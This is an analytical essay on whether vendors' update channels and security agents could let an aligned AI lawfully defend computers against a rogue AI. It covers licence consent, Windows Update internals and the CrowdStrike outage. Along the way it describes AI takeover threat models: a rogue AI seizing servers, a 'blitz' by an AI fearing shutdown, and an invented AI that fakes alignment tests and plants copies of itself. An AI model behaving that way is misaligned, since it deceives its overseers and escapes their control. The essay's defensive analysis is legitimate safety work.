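# Software updates and security agents as a lawful route for defensive AI

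## What is the case for reaching computers through access their owners have already granted?

Most computers run software that its maker can change remotely. A phone downloads a new version of its operating system overnight while it charges, then restarts. A web browser updates itself the next time its user closes it. Both use an *update channel*, the system through which a vendor (the company that makes a product and controls its updates) delivers signed software changes to the machines that run the product. The vendor signs each update with a secret cryptographic key so that the machine can tell it from a forgery. Owners agree to this arrangement when they accept the terms of use, which most of them don't read. They benefit from it because attackers find flaws in programs, and few owners could fix those flaws themselves.

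The machines at the receiving end are *endpoints*, the computers, phones and servers at the edge of a network on which people or programs do their work. Many endpoints, especially in companies, also carry an *endpoint security agent*, a program with high privileges that monitors the machine for attacks and can act on it at a remote operator's command. For example, if an employee opens a malicious attachment, the agent can disconnect the laptop from the office network. Some agents run partly in the *kernel*, the core of an operating system, whose code can read or change everything on the machine. Ordinary programs depend on the kernel even for basic tasks such as saving a file to disk.

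Vendors built software update systems and security agents to fix bugs and catch criminals. The same tools might also help defend against a rogue AI, meaning one that pursues its own ends outside anyone's legitimate control. Such an AI could use other people's computers to run copies of itself, steal and hide. An aligned AI, one that does what its legitimate operators intend within the law, might secure those machines first if it worked for a company that already has access to them.

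### Using up the free energy

In a more general form of the idea of getting there first, aligned systems spread through the economy and doing useful work would use up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI would otherwise exploit. This version came up in a discussion under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's pessimism about advanced AI. Yudkowsky had argued that whoever first builds a safe and powerful AI must use it for some drastic act that stops everyone else from building an unsafe one. The alternative requires neither such an act nor a developer with a decisive lead over the rest of the world.

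In physics, free energy is energy available to do work. The term entered this debate through economics. Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which is about a generalised notion of efficient markets, has a chapter called "An Equilibrium of No Free Energy". In a busy stock market, an obviously underpriced share does not stay underpriced for long, because traders buy it until the price has risen and no easy profit is left. A server with a well-known hole in its software is free energy of the same kind, a resource available to anyone who can exploit it. If an aligned system has already closed the hole, a rogue AI that arrives later can't use it to get into the server.

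Traders seeking profit remove the free energy from a stock market, but computer security has no equally dependable way of removing it. The owner of a neglected server may lose very little when an intruder uses it to attack somebody else, and a stranger willing to repair it would earn nothing and might be committing a crime. Vulnerabilities therefore stay open for months or years. For the free-energy argument to work, there must be a defender who has both a reason to fix other people's machines and permission to do so.

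Computers are one of several things that aligned systems might occupy or strengthen. These systems could also take the jobs that unaligned systems would have done, improve the equipment of armies and police forces until a misaligned AI had no great advantage over them, help negotiate and enforce agreements on dangerous technologies, and do alignment research. For computers, the proposal has a mild version and a harsh one. In the mild version, defences improve until machines are very hard to hack. In the harsh version, meant only for the worst case, defences stay poor, but an aligned AI compromises any vulnerable machine before a misaligned one can. The harsh version resembles a white worm, a self-spreading program that breaks into machines in order to protect them.

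### The law binds one side

The harsh version is a crime, at least when a private company carries it out. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds a general argument on the fact that a rogue AI can ignore the law while its opponent cannot. An AI that follows its operators' intentions acts on behalf of people, companies or organisations that can be held legally liable, so in practice they will keep it within the law. A rogue AI answers to nobody, so it can copy itself to every server it manages to hack, pay people from hacked bank accounts, and gather resources without anyone's consent.

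The post argues that the legal limits on a defensive AI are fairly firm. Public anger at a lawbreaking AI would grow with the AI's power, and at the extreme the AI might have to take over the world itself to keep breaking the law even slightly. Legislatures could write looser rules for defensive systems, but those rules might themselves be dangerous and would be hard to pass while the public does not understand the risk.

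This overstates the case somewhat. Companies do break laws when they expect to get away with it, and some public bodies may lawfully do things that would be crimes for a private hacker. The post lists five possible models for a defensive AI (private security companies, the police, the army, the security services and a sovereign), and the constraint affects a private security company very differently from a sovereign. Still, the asymmetry seems about right for a commercial vendor with customers, insurers and a legal department.

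A defensive AI may have legal access to money, manpower, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, all of which a rogue AI would have to steal or fake. The same is true of software update channels. A vendor can reach machines through its update channel, so it doesn't have to find a flaw in each kind of machine as an intruder does.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that in many scenarios powerful good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, able to do most of what human minds can do) would fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, resources may run short, and an adequate defence may have to prevent bad AGIs from being created at all. He doubts that better cybersecurity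 would solve these problems. The measures he thinks might solve them are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that no longer accept human correction, or building an enormous defence system after an AGI catastrophe. He expects none of these to come easily, partly because responsible actors are reluctant to use AGIs aggressively.

A vendor could have every legal right it needs and still refuse to let an AI change a hundred million machines. But vendors seem better placed than Byrnes's imagined defenders, because they have changed other people's machines under human supervision for decades. An AI that drafts a repair for engineers to check and release requires far less trust than one that acts across the network on its own judgement. It is unclear how much of that supervision could continue during an attack that moves faster than people can respond.

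### Permission that somebody already holds

According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a defensive AI has legal permission to stop an offensive AI on someone's computer if the owner approves. Without approval, perhaps only an official police AI could act, and then only against an AI that is itself breaking the law, though the details vary by country. Getting approval during an attack would be impractical, because nobody could contact the owners of a billion computers in time.

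The reply is that nobody has to, because for most machines somebody already holds permission. The phone's owner gave it to the maker of the operating system, and the employer gave it to the security company whose agent runs on the staff laptops. An aligned AI working for either firm would act under an agreement that predates the emergency. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. **Access exists.** For the machines in question, some vendor can already change the software or act on the machine remotely.
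2. **Consent covers the defensive act.** What the owner agreed to, read together with the law, permits the particular thing the AI would do.
3. **The act is fast enough.** The protection reaches the machine before the rogue AI does, or the recovery comes before the loss is permanent.
4. **The reach is wide enough.** The machines that no vendor can protect are too few, or too unimportant, to give a rogue AI what it needs.
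5. **The channel stays in good hands.** The vendor, its signing keys and the AI that works for it all remain under the control of people whom the owners had reason to trust.

If all five conditions hold, a rogue AI loses most of the computers it might have taken, and nobody has broken into anything. But the argument fails if any one of them is missing. A vendor that can reach every computer is still an intruder if the owners haven't consented, and their consent helps little if the fix arrives a week late.

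The second premise has no single answer, because "defensive act" covers very different things. *Hardening* means changing a machine to make it harder to compromise, as when an update switches off a remote-login service on an office PC that nobody logs into remotely. *Cleaning* means removing an intruder's software or access from a compromised machine, as when a security program deletes password-stealing software that came with a pirated game. *Commandeering* means using a machine's computing power, bandwidth or network position for a purpose other than serving its owner. A vendor that made a family's idle desktop search strangers' servers for flaws every night would be commandeering it, even if the cause were good. The same channel could deliver all three, but an owner who has agreed to hardening has not obviously agreed to commandeering, and the ethical tests for each also differ.

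How much the third premise requires depends on what kind of rogue AI one expects. In one scenario in the 2025 post, an AI works its way into the economy over a long period and strikes only when it is ready. Vendors would then have many ordinary rounds of updates in which to shrink its opportunities. In the other scenario, a "blitz", an AI fresh from the laboratory attacks through whatever vulnerabilities exist that day. According to the post, an AI might do this rather than wait for better odds because it expects its developer to shut it down or replace it within months, and prefers a poor chance of success to certain defeat. It may also be overconfident. Most of the hardening that helps against a blitz would have to be done beforehand, and cleaning would have to deal with whatever that hardening did not prevent.

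### Weak links, wrong threats and single points of failure

A critic in the same 2022 discussion was sympathetic to the free-energy proposal. The critic favoured raising the general level of security, because an unaligned AI can make less money in a more efficient stock market and steal fewer computers when they are better secured. But the critic still had three worries, all of them relevant to the vendor's route.

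An intelligent adversary attacks the weakest link. Protecting half the machines would prevent half the damage if failures struck at random, but it may prevent almost none when an opponent chooses the targets, and each further gain in real safety takes a great deal of work. The 2025 post states a stark version of this as the single domain theorem: if the attacker wins in even one domain that suffices for takeover, the whole defence fails. That is nearly true by definition, and the difficulty lies in knowing what suffices. For computers, this depends on why the rogue AI wants them. If it wants computing power in bulk, every machine that a vendor secures reduces the supply, so partial coverage helps roughly in proportion. If it wants the one neglected controller that gives access to a particular laboratory or power station, patching a continent's phones won't stop it. The fourth premise is much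 easier to defend in the first case.

Defences may also develop around the wrong threat. Great powers spy on each other, which probably makes the world's security better than it would otherwise be. But no great power wants to release a plague that kills everyone, so their rivalry does not necessarily produce good defences against plagues, and AI may uncover kinds of attack for which nobody has prepared. On endpoints, this is a bigger problem for security agents than for patches, which close a hole to all attackers regardless of their aims. A security agent has to recognise hostile behaviour, and its makers have learned what that looks like from thieves, extortionists and spies. A rogue AI that used only a little processing time and touched no files might not resemble any of these.

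The last worry is that centralisation creates fragility. A sophisticated economy may well be less resilient to disruption than a simple one, since much of its sophistication went into improving returns in peacetime. Update channels are among the clearest examples. One company's signing key controls an enormous number of machines because that is the cheapest way to maintain them, so anyone who captures the key can take over those machines without having to defeat each machine's defences.

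The capture could also come from inside. The 2025 post includes an invented case in which an AI called LogiCore-7 passes its developers' alignment tests, then uses its legitimate access to plant copies of its core processes in neighbouring systems, on the pretext of making them more fault-tolerant. In the story, other layers of monitoring detect the pattern and human operators contain it. If the same AI were in charge of an operating system's updates, the owners' consent would protect the AI, because every change it made would carry a valid signature. This puts the fourth and fifth premises in tension. Concentrating access to most of the world's computers among fewer parties improves coverage, but it also increases what a rogue AI gains by taking over one of them.

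## What can a vendor do to a machine through updates and security agents?

On 10 November 2026 Microsoft released KB5132061, that month's security update for Windows 11. According to @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026), a report on a Japanese trade site, Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws in Windows and other components that month. The update also fixed a fault in some USB headsets that September's update had caused, and redesigned File Explorer's right-click menu. PCs that log in to each other over NTLM, an old Windows protocol, now offer to sign their messages by default, which makes a login harder for an intruder to hijack. Owners can install the whole package or postpone it, but they can't choose individual changes.

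An update channel covers only the vendor's product. Attackers were already exploiting a flaw in Outlook that November, and Microsoft fixed it through a separate update for Office. A PC with only KB5132061 installed was still exposed.

### From Microsoft's servers to the PC

To make an update, Microsoft's engineers change the source code, compile it into new system files and test the result. A signing system then computes a hash of the files, a short value that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs it with Microsoft's secret key. To publish the update, Microsoft copies the files to content delivery networks, which have servers around the world so that each PC can download from one nearby. It also adds the update to the list on its own update servers.

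The PC has to request the update from Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *How Windows Update works*, it does so at random intervals, so that a billion machines don't all connect at once. A PC that is switched off or offline gets no update. The connection is encrypted and "pinned", meaning that the PC disconnects unless the server presents a certificate from Microsoft's own Windows Update issuer. This stops an impostor from sending the PC a false list of updates.

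The PC determines which updates apply to it and checks any policies an administrator has set. Microsoft's *Windows client updates, channels, and tools* describes this step as invisible to the user. In many companies, the PC contacts a company-run server instead of Microsoft at this stage, and the company decides which updates to approve.

A PC checks the signature and hash of each update file, regardless of where the file came from, and won't install the update if either is wrong. The files may therefore travel over unencrypted HTTP or come in pieces from other PCs. Microsoft's *Windows Update security* explains that an encrypted connection would only prove that the PC was talking to the delivery network, which Microsoft does not control, and would not show whether somebody had altered the file there.

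A component called the arbiter then compares the PC with the update's metadata and lists the files the PC needs and what the installer should do with them. The installer runs with system privileges, so it can replace parts of Windows that the PC's owner could not normally edit. Most updates finish with a restart, because programs already in memory keep using the old code until then. If the owner has chosen automatic installation, Windows usually restarts the PC by itself. Afterwards the PC reports whether the installation worked, so Microsoft can notice a faulty update and stop offering it.

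Updates can also make changes that an owner has no practical way to reverse. In July 2025 Microsoft altered Netlogon, a protocol that computers in a company network use to find and talk to the servers that check logins. The update hardened customers' servers by making them refuse certain anonymous requests. Microsoft's *Windows message center* warned that the change might break connections with Samba, a free program that lets other systems join Windows networks, and that no policy setting could undo it.

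Some updates replace the software that installs updates. Microsoft notes that these "servicing stack" updates cannot be uninstalled. KB5132061 also carried data for the rollout of new Secure Boot certificates, which determine what software a PC can start before Windows loads. A vendor with this access can change both the machine and its rules for accepting later changes.

### What a signature proves

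A valid signature proves that someone who could use Microsoft's key signed these exact files and that nobody has altered them since. This is a strong guarantee against outsiders, but it doesn't show whether the code is good, whether the machine's owner would want it, or whether the person or program that requested the signature had permission to do so.

Attackers already exploit software that is signed but unsafe. A driver is a program that lets the operating system work a device, and many drivers run in the kernel. Ransomware gangs bring a copy of a genuine driver that Windows trusts but that has a known flaw, load it, and use the flaw to shut down the PC's security software. According to Help Net Security's *Elastic Defend now covers 800+ vulnerable drivers* (2026), one favourite, a validly signed driver from the antivirus company Avast, turned up in two separate attack campaigns.

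The same holds for a patch that an AI has drafted, so whatever checking takes place has to happen before Microsoft signs it.

### Patching without a restart, and taking a patch back

People put off the restarts that updates require. *Hotpatching* avoids them for many security fixes. The update loads a corrected version of a function into memory and redirects the running program's calls from the old function to the new one. This method suits small repairs but not large changes, so every three months Microsoft still issues a full update that requires a restart, and the hotpatches in between build on it.

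Microsoft has been making hotpatching standard on company-managed machines. Since July 2025, new update policies in Windows Autopatch, its service for automating updates, have enabled it unless an administrator opts out, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft is rewriting Windows patch guidance because of AI* describes it as the default on supported systems. This matters when a defender needs to act quickly, because a hotpatch takes effect without a restart and so protects a laptop even if its user keeps postponing one.

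Microsoft can also undo some changes remotely, through *Known Issue Rollback*. When it fixes an ordinary bug, it can leave the old code alongside the new, with a switch that selects between them. If the new code breaks something, Microsoft sends out a small configuration change that returns affected PCs to the old version. Microsoft presents this as a way to make a PC usable again quickly after a bad update. It does not cover security fixes, because restoring the old code would reopen the vulnerability. If an AI's emergency security patch crashed a million machines, Microsoft would have to withdraw it by slower means or write another patch.

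### Content updates travel faster

Attackers change their methods every day, so security companies can't wait for a monthly release. They send *content updates*, which are new detection data or configuration for an agent already on the machine. These updates change what the agent looks for without changing the program itself.

Elastic, which sells one such agent, has automated its defense against the flawed drivers. Its system monitors three public sources that list dangerous drivers and writes a detection rule for each driver it doesn't already cover, using the driver's signature and file characteristics. It then deploys the rule immediately. Customers who have switched the protection on don't have to install anything or change any settings. The automated system started with 65 rules in 2023, and the library now covers more than 800 drivers. Elastic also publishes every rule, so outsiders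 can check what it blocks on its customers' machines.

CrowdStrike distinguishes two kinds of update to its Falcon agent, which is among the most widely used in large companies. A *sensor release* is a new version of the agent itself, and customers can delay it. A cautious bank, for example, might keep its servers one or two versions behind the latest. *Rapid Response Content* is data that tells the existing agent which patterns of behaviour to look for. Because data seemed less risky than code, before July 2024 CrowdStrike sent this content to all connected machines at once, including those of customers who had deliberately stayed on an older release. That month, a faulty content file crashed the part of the agent that runs in the kernel, which crashed millions of Windows computers.

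CrowdStrike now releases Rapid Response Content in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers choose when and where to take it. Microsoft requires all the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, which according to SecurityWeek means sending them to successive groups of machines and monitoring the results. These rules are sensible, but they slow the fastest channel a defensive AI could use.

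Updates can deliver new abilities as well as new data. In late 2026 Microsoft was adding a clipboard monitor to Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. It looks for malicious commands that a web page has tricked someone into copying, and clears them before the person can paste and run them. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), the clearing function was due to reach all devices running Defender Antivirus by the end of the year, though hardly any of their users will have heard of it.

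### Commands to a single machine

An update goes to a whole class of machines, but an operator can also send a security agent orders about a single laptop. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, the version of Defender for organisations, offers roughly these:

- **Isolate the machine.** The agent cuts its network connections except the one to Defender's own service, so the operator can still investigate and later release it.
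- **Stop a process and quarantine its file.** The agent ends the running program and locks the file away where nothing can start it.
- **Restrict which programs may run.** Only programs with a signature that traces back to Microsoft will start.
- **Scan the machine or collect evidence from it.** The evidence includes lists of running programs, network connections and scheduled tasks.
- **Open a live session.** The operator types commands on the machine from afar, fetches files from it and runs scripts on it.

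The live session is by far the most powerful, since a script can do nearly anything an administrator at the keyboard could. *New features in Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* describes a library where security staff can store files and scripts for these sessions. If an AI had to remove an intruder from ten thousand machines, it would probably use something like this, and a mistake in the script would reach all of them.

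Defender can also limit the harm from a machine that has no agent. If an unknown device on the office network starts attacking its neighbours, the neighbours that run Defender can refuse all traffic to and from its address. Microsoft calls this containing an undiscovered device. It protects the other machines but doesn't change anything on the device itself, which the intruder still controls.

These orders normally come from the customer's own security staff or a firm the customer has hired, and the vendor relays them through its cloud service. Microsoft's Selective Response Actions, a feature in preview in 2026, lets customers limit drastic commands on their most sensitive systems, such as the servers that hold everyone's login details. A wrongly timed isolation would do the most harm on those machines, and they are also the ones a rogue AI would most want.

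### Four routes to the same laptop

Four channels may reach an ordinary office laptop at once. The operating system and the browser update separately, a security agent monitors the machine, and the employer's device-management system, such as Microsoft's Intune, sets the laptop's rules and installs its software.

Employers have more power than home users to delay Windows updates, but Microsoft now wants them to delay them less. It advises companies to wait fewer than three days before offering a security update to their machines, to set an installation deadline of zero or one day, and to allow a grace period of at most two days before a forced restart.

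Windows 11 was on over a billion devices in February 2026, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026). CrowdStrike claimed "hundreds of millions of devices" for its agent in December, but that is a loose figure from a press release and deserves less weight than a proper count.

| Channel | Privileges | Who can defer or refuse | Usual delay | Official count |
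|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system (Windows 11) | Everything, including the kernel and the installer | Home users can pause for a time; companies can defer or withhold approval | Days, often until a restart | Over 1 billion devices, according to Microsoft |
| Browser (Edge on Windows) | The browser and whatever passes through it; the updater usually has system privileges | Companies, by policy; home users mainly by not closing the browser | Hours to days | Falls within the Windows figure |
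| Security agent (Falcon) | System privileges and, on Windows, kernel code | The customer, for new versions and now for content too | Minutes to hours for content; longer for new versions | "Hundreds of millions", according to CrowdStrike |
| Company device management (Intune on Windows) | Settings, software and scripts with system privileges; can erase the machine | The employer decides; staff usually cannot refuse on a company machine | Minutes to hours if the machine is online | Overlaps with the Windows figure |

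Adding these numbers together could count the same laptop several times, since it can appear in every row. The overlap helps a defender in one way, because a machine whose Windows updates have stalled may still respond to its security agent.

The table also leaves out phones. Apple and Google run comparable update channels for them, but an outside security company can do far less on a phone than on a PC because a phone's operating system isolates each app. A defensive AI would therefore need help from the operating system's maker to clean phones.

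### Moving security products out of the kernel

An agent that runs partly in the kernel is hard for an intruder to switch off, but a bug in that part can crash the whole machine, as a bug in CrowdStrike's agent did. After that outage, Microsoft began building a way for agents to work from *user mode*, the less privileged level where ordinary programs run.

This system, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Windows monitors kernel activity and reports it to the security product, which can request that Windows block something. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, the first version covers files, processes, the registry (the database of Windows settings) and the Object Manager, which keeps track of the resources that programs have open. If a security product stops Windows from starting properly, Windows has ways to recover.

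Products will adopt it gradually. Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint were due to adopt it by the end of 2026, CrowdStrike's Falcon in the first quarter of 2027, and ESET's product in February. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI plan to follow in the first half of the year. Microsoft's own Defender will have only a preview in the first quarter.

However, vendors can adopt the platform without leaving the kernel. CrowdStrike's technology chief said the platform would "augment" Falcon customers' existing kernel protection. There is no general ban on kernel drivers (ilsoftware.it, *Microsoft cambia Windows 11*), and Microsoft has given no date by which all vendors must be out (OKdiario, *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos*). At the end of 2026, leaving the kernel was optional, and the large vendors had agreed to try it.

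If all security agents left the Windows kernel, their vendors would lose the ability to inspect or alter it directly and would see only the events that Microsoft chose to pass on. An intruder who got into the kernel through a flawed driver would then be working at a deeper level than the agent used to detect him. Vendors would still keep most of their practical reach, because a user-mode agent with system privileges can stop a process, quarantine a file, run a script, receive new detection data, and isolate a machine through the Windows firewall.

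The larger effect would be that fewer companies hold the deepest access, so fewer could crash or take over a billion PCs by accident or through a stolen key. But Microsoft would remain one of them. According to ilsoftware.it, security companies will probably lose some independence as detection comes to run through a central component of Windows. Independent agents that might notice a problem with Windows would then depend on Windows itself to report it.

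### What an AI already operates

These systems don't require a human operator. Detection rules and updates are files, and another program can order Defender to isolate a machine just as a person can. The vendor and the customer decide how much an AI may do, and so far they have allowed it least where the change is permanent and goes to everyone.

Microsoft uses an AI system called MDASH to search Windows for flaws. It also helps draft the fixes, according to Endicott (2026) in *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do*. Before any engineer sees a suspected flaw, one set of models generates arguments for and against its being real, and another stage tries to prove it, according to Sweezy (2026) in *Microsoft Overhauls Windows Security For Faster AI Threat Discovery*. Engineers still check the code that the models write, and people make the final decision, according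 to Punto Informatico's *Windows 11*, an Italian report from November 2026. With around a thousand flaws to fix each month, it is unclear how closely they can check each one.

Elastic's driver rules get less human attention. Its system writes and deploys them automatically, and the company mentions no approval step for individual rules. The risk is probably acceptable because each rule is narrow and public. A bad rule might block a harmless driver on some machines, which would be only a nuisance unless those machines need the driver to work.

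Microsoft's *vulnerability shielding*, released as a preview in November 2026, comes closest to the defensive AI of the original argument. It protects a machine with a known vulnerability that has not yet been patched. The AI analyzes the threat and the customer's network, then picks the narrowest restriction that would keep an attacker from reaching the vulnerability, such as blocking a network connection, closing an access path or reducing a program's permissions. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), the feature is on by default and applies these restrictions autonomously during an active attack.

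Microsoft also advertises autonomous protection before an attack, but at that stage the AI can only propose restrictions, according to Clubic's French report *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables*. It simulates the effects against 90 days of the customer's real activity, and an administrator has to approve the plan before it takes effect. Once an attack is under way, Defender may act without waiting for approval. Administrators can see what it has done, undo it and exempt particular machines, and the restrictions end automatically when the patch is in place.

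An AI is thus already hardening other people's computers during attacks, with permission and without waiting for a person. Only organisations that pay for Microsoft's professional security products get this protection, so a family PC with the free antivirus doesn't. The preventive hardening starts with one class of flaw, the kind that lets an attacker run code remotely on a server.

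## What have users and companies agreed to?

Windows 11 users agree to updates through a three-sentence clause in the licence (Microsoft, 2024). Under this clause, the software checks for updates "and downloads and installs them for you", and users may get updates only from Microsoft or authorised sources. By accepting the licence, users agree to receive these updates "without any additional notice". The clause does not distinguish security fixes from other changes, such as a redesigned menu, and it sets no limit on what an update may change.

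Elsewhere in the licence, users agree to more specific acts. If a PC has no working antivirus program, Windows turns on its own antivirus program and may remove the old one. If a copy of Windows fails activation, which checks that it is genuine, Windows tries to replace any altered Microsoft files with the originals. Microsoft presumably wrote that clause to deal with pirated copies, but replacing altered system files is also a sensible first step in cleaning an infected PC. Users also agree that Microsoft may collect, use and disclose the information described in its separate privacy statement.

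Apple's *visionOS Software License Agreement*, which covers the operating system of its Vision Pro headset, gives more detail. Apple may automatically install changes that include new features, security responses and system files. The agreement includes instructions for turning off automatic updates of the operating system. An older iPhone licence let users turn automatic updates off "altogether", but headset owners who turn them off may still receive some system files "to address legal, regulatory, public safety, or technical considerations". Apple's examples are fonts, language models, voice files and firmware for accessories, but the list is open-ended. A lawyer might argue that "public safety" covers an emergency defence against a rogue AI, though Apple's examples would not lead an owner to expect one.

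Apple is stricter about data. It promises not to receive information designed to stay on the device unless the user explicitly asks or permits it. That would hamper an AI trying to clean the device, because the AI would probably have to search the owner's files to find an intruder.

Chrome's own terms contain no update clause, but they bind users to Google's general terms of service (Google, 2025). Under those general terms, software "sometimes updates automatically on your device" when a new version or feature is available, and some services let users adjust this (Google, 2024). The European version has a clearer rule, under which Google may automatically install updates that address significant safety or security risks, while users choose whether to install the others (Google, 2024).

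Google claimed a stronger emergency power over apps from Google Play, the Android app shop. Under the Play terms that applied until 22 July 2026 (Google, 2024), it could complete an update "irrespective of your Update settings" if the update would fix a critical vulnerability or prevent abuse. The clause that allowed this begins "If it is determined", and Google doesn't say who decides. Google could also remove or block apps known to be harmful. Users could disable some of these protections, though Google might still receive information about the apps they had installed from Play.

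The new Play terms include a section on Android's system services, which may use mobile data in the background, according to Android Authority. In the same month, Google added a section to its general terms for Europeans on background internet use and who pays for it. Both additions concern traffic that Google's own services need. None of these update clauses mentions using an owner's processor or connection to defend other people's computers.

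### Agreement without reading

Consent usually carries much moral weight only if the person knows what they are agreeing to, has a reasonable alternative, agrees to something with limits, and can change their mind later. Software licences raise problems with all four conditions.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. A quick sign-up option let students skip the privacy policy, and 74% took it. The policy would have taken an average adult about 30 minutes to read, but the students who didn't skip it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. The terms of service would have taken about 15 minutes, and students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The researchers had planted a clause under which users paid for the service with their first-born child, and another that let NameDrop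 share data with employers and the US National Security Agency. By their count, 98% of the students missed these clauses.

The students had little at stake, and some may have noticed the clause about the child and taken it for a joke. But people have even less reason to read a Windows licence, since most have already paid for the computer before they see the licence.

Experience does not seem to teach people what updates do, which makes unread terms matter more. For *Out of the Loop* (2014), Rick Wash and colleagues interviewed and surveyed 37 Windows 7 users about what they wanted from updates and what they thought was happening, then compared the answers with logs from the users' computers. Twenty-eight misunderstood what was happening on their computer, and more than half could not get it to do what they intended. The sample is small and Windows has changed a good deal since, but the study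 suggests that an update setting does not reliably show what the owner wants.

In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn proposed that a customer who signs a standard form specifically agrees only to the few terms the two sides discussed. The customer also gives blanket assent to the rest, except for any terms that are unreasonable or indecent. On this view, a Windows user has agreed to security patches even without reading the terms, because anyone would expect them from the maker of an operating system. The user has not agreed to a surprising term, such as one that demands their first-born child. The same reasoning may help explain why owners were angry when Microsoft pushed them into upgrading to Windows 10.

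Llewellyn's view seems about right for software. It covers nearly all hardening of a vendor's own product, but much less of what else a defensive AI might do, because most owners have no expectations about those other actions.

### Saying no

People who reject the Windows licence may not use Windows. They can ask for a refund, but the seller may require them to return the whole computer. Apple likewise tells people who reject its terms not to use the headset, and lets recent buyers return it. Switching to another large vendor mostly means accepting another automatic-update clause. People who need a computer for work or school therefore have little choice, although this is easier to excuse when they are made to accept a free repair.

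Withdrawing consent later can be just as awkward. Microsoft tells Canadian users that they may stop updates by turning off internet access, and that the updates will resume when they reconnect. This option is impractical for most people, who need their PCs to be online.

iPhone owners have a proper switch. It may not stay where they left it, however. In December 2025, after installing iOS 26.2, some owners saw a notice that future updates would download and install automatically. Tapping Continue turned the option on, according to MacRumors' *PSA* (2025). The screen also offered "Only Download Automatically", which left automatic installation off but was easy to miss. Apple probably protected a lot of neglected phones this way. Yet an owner who had deliberately switched updates off, and tapped Continue to get past a screen, has hardly changed their mind.

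Windows users also agree to bear most of the loss if an update goes wrong. Microsoft excludes compensation for lost profits and other damage. Where local law still allows damages, the licence caps them at what the user paid for the software, or $50 if it was free. If an AI's faulty repair closed a small shop for a week, the owner might get back only the price of Windows. Local law may override these limits, but the owner might have to dispute them with Microsoft.

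### Who agreed, and for whom

Large companies are in a better position than consumers. Microsoft's volume customers have their own agreement instead of the consumer licence, and a bank can afford lawyers to negotiate the terms on notice and liability. It can also test an update on a few machines before accepting it for the rest.

Companies also agree to broad terms. In Google's *License Agreement for Chrome Device Management*, the customer accepts automatic updates that may contain "new software modules and/or completely new versions". The main difference from a consumer who clicks to accept is that a company signing this agreement knows it is buying remote management and can pay someone to read the contract. A dental practice with six PCs falls between the two. It has a business contract, but probably nobody there has read it, and the vendor won't rewrite a clause for six machines.

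Security companies ask customers to confirm that they have the right to grant access. Under CrowdStrike's standard terms, the customer warrants that it controls the systems where the agent runs, or has the right to use them, and that it has given CrowdStrike whatever authorisation computer-crime laws require to access them. This is about as explicit as permission to enter a computer gets. The permission is for the service the customer bought, so it would cover an AI that hunts for intruders on the customer's network much more clearly than one that uses the network to hunt for them elsewhere.

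The person who accepts the terms is often not the person using the computer. An employee works on a laptop under terms that the employer accepted, and one parent may accept the terms for a PC that the whole family uses. Microsoft deals with this by treating use of the software as agreement, so by Microsoft's account even a child who borrows the PC for homework has agreed to the terms, including an arbitration clause.

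Whoever agrees to an update or a security agent may be agreeing on behalf of other people who use the machine or have data on it. This hardly matters for a patch, since everyone who uses the machine benefits. It matters more when a defender wants to read files, disconnect the machine from the network or erase it. An employer may permit all of these on a work laptop that might also hold the employee's family photographs. A security agent on a clinic's server can open the records of patients who have never heard of the company that supplies it.

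### Kaspersky becomes UltraAV

In June 2024 the US government banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling its products in the United States and, after 29 September, from updating its American customers' software. Kaspersky arranged to move those customers to UltraAV, a product of the American company Pango, and emailed them in early September that UltraAV would take over their protection.

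On 19 September Kaspersky sent its American customers' Windows PCs an update that removed its own program and installed UltraAV. According to *Kaspersky deletes itself, installs UltraAV antivirus without warning* (2024), a report by the news site BleepingComputer, Kaspersky had not told customers in its emails that this would happen automatically. One customer feared that a virus had deleted Kaspersky. Some found that a program called UltraVPN had been installed too, and some who removed UltraAV saw it return after a restart.

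Kaspersky replied that it had informed eligible customers by email, and that the update prevented a gap in protection when its own service ended. Its concern about a gap was reasonable, because many people would have ignored an email asking them to install something. But PCs without UltraAV would still have had protection, because under the Windows licence, Microsoft's own antivirus turns on when another product is missing or has expired.

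Customers who read Kaspersky's email knew that a change was coming, but they had not agreed to this particular act. "Updates" to an antivirus program can include new features and even a complete rewrite, but they can hardly include another company's product. Kaspersky also had about three months between the ban and the deadline, which was plenty of time to ask customers on screen for their agreement.

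Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, saw the episode as proof of how much control Kaspersky had over its customers' machines. The same could be said of any antivirus company. Kaspersky used that control openly and for a defensible purpose, but many customers still felt that somebody had broken in. A defensive AI that removed and installed programs overnight would probably provoke the same reaction, at least among people who had not yet seen any sign of the threat.

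### Does permission given to a vendor cover its AI?

Microsoft, Apple and Google do not specify in their update clauses whether a person or an AI decides what to send. Google comes closest to addressing this in its general terms, where it says it uses AI and machine learning to detect and block spam and malware.

The simplest argument that existing consent is enough treats the AI as one of the vendor's tools, which the vendor can change without asking users for permission again. Users agreed to receive updates from Microsoft, and Microsoft never promised that a human would write or choose them. Automatic tests and malware classifiers already help determine what reaches a PC, and nobody asks the owners about those. A program can't sign a contract or pay damages, so Microsoft remains responsible for what its AI does, as it is for the work of its engineers.

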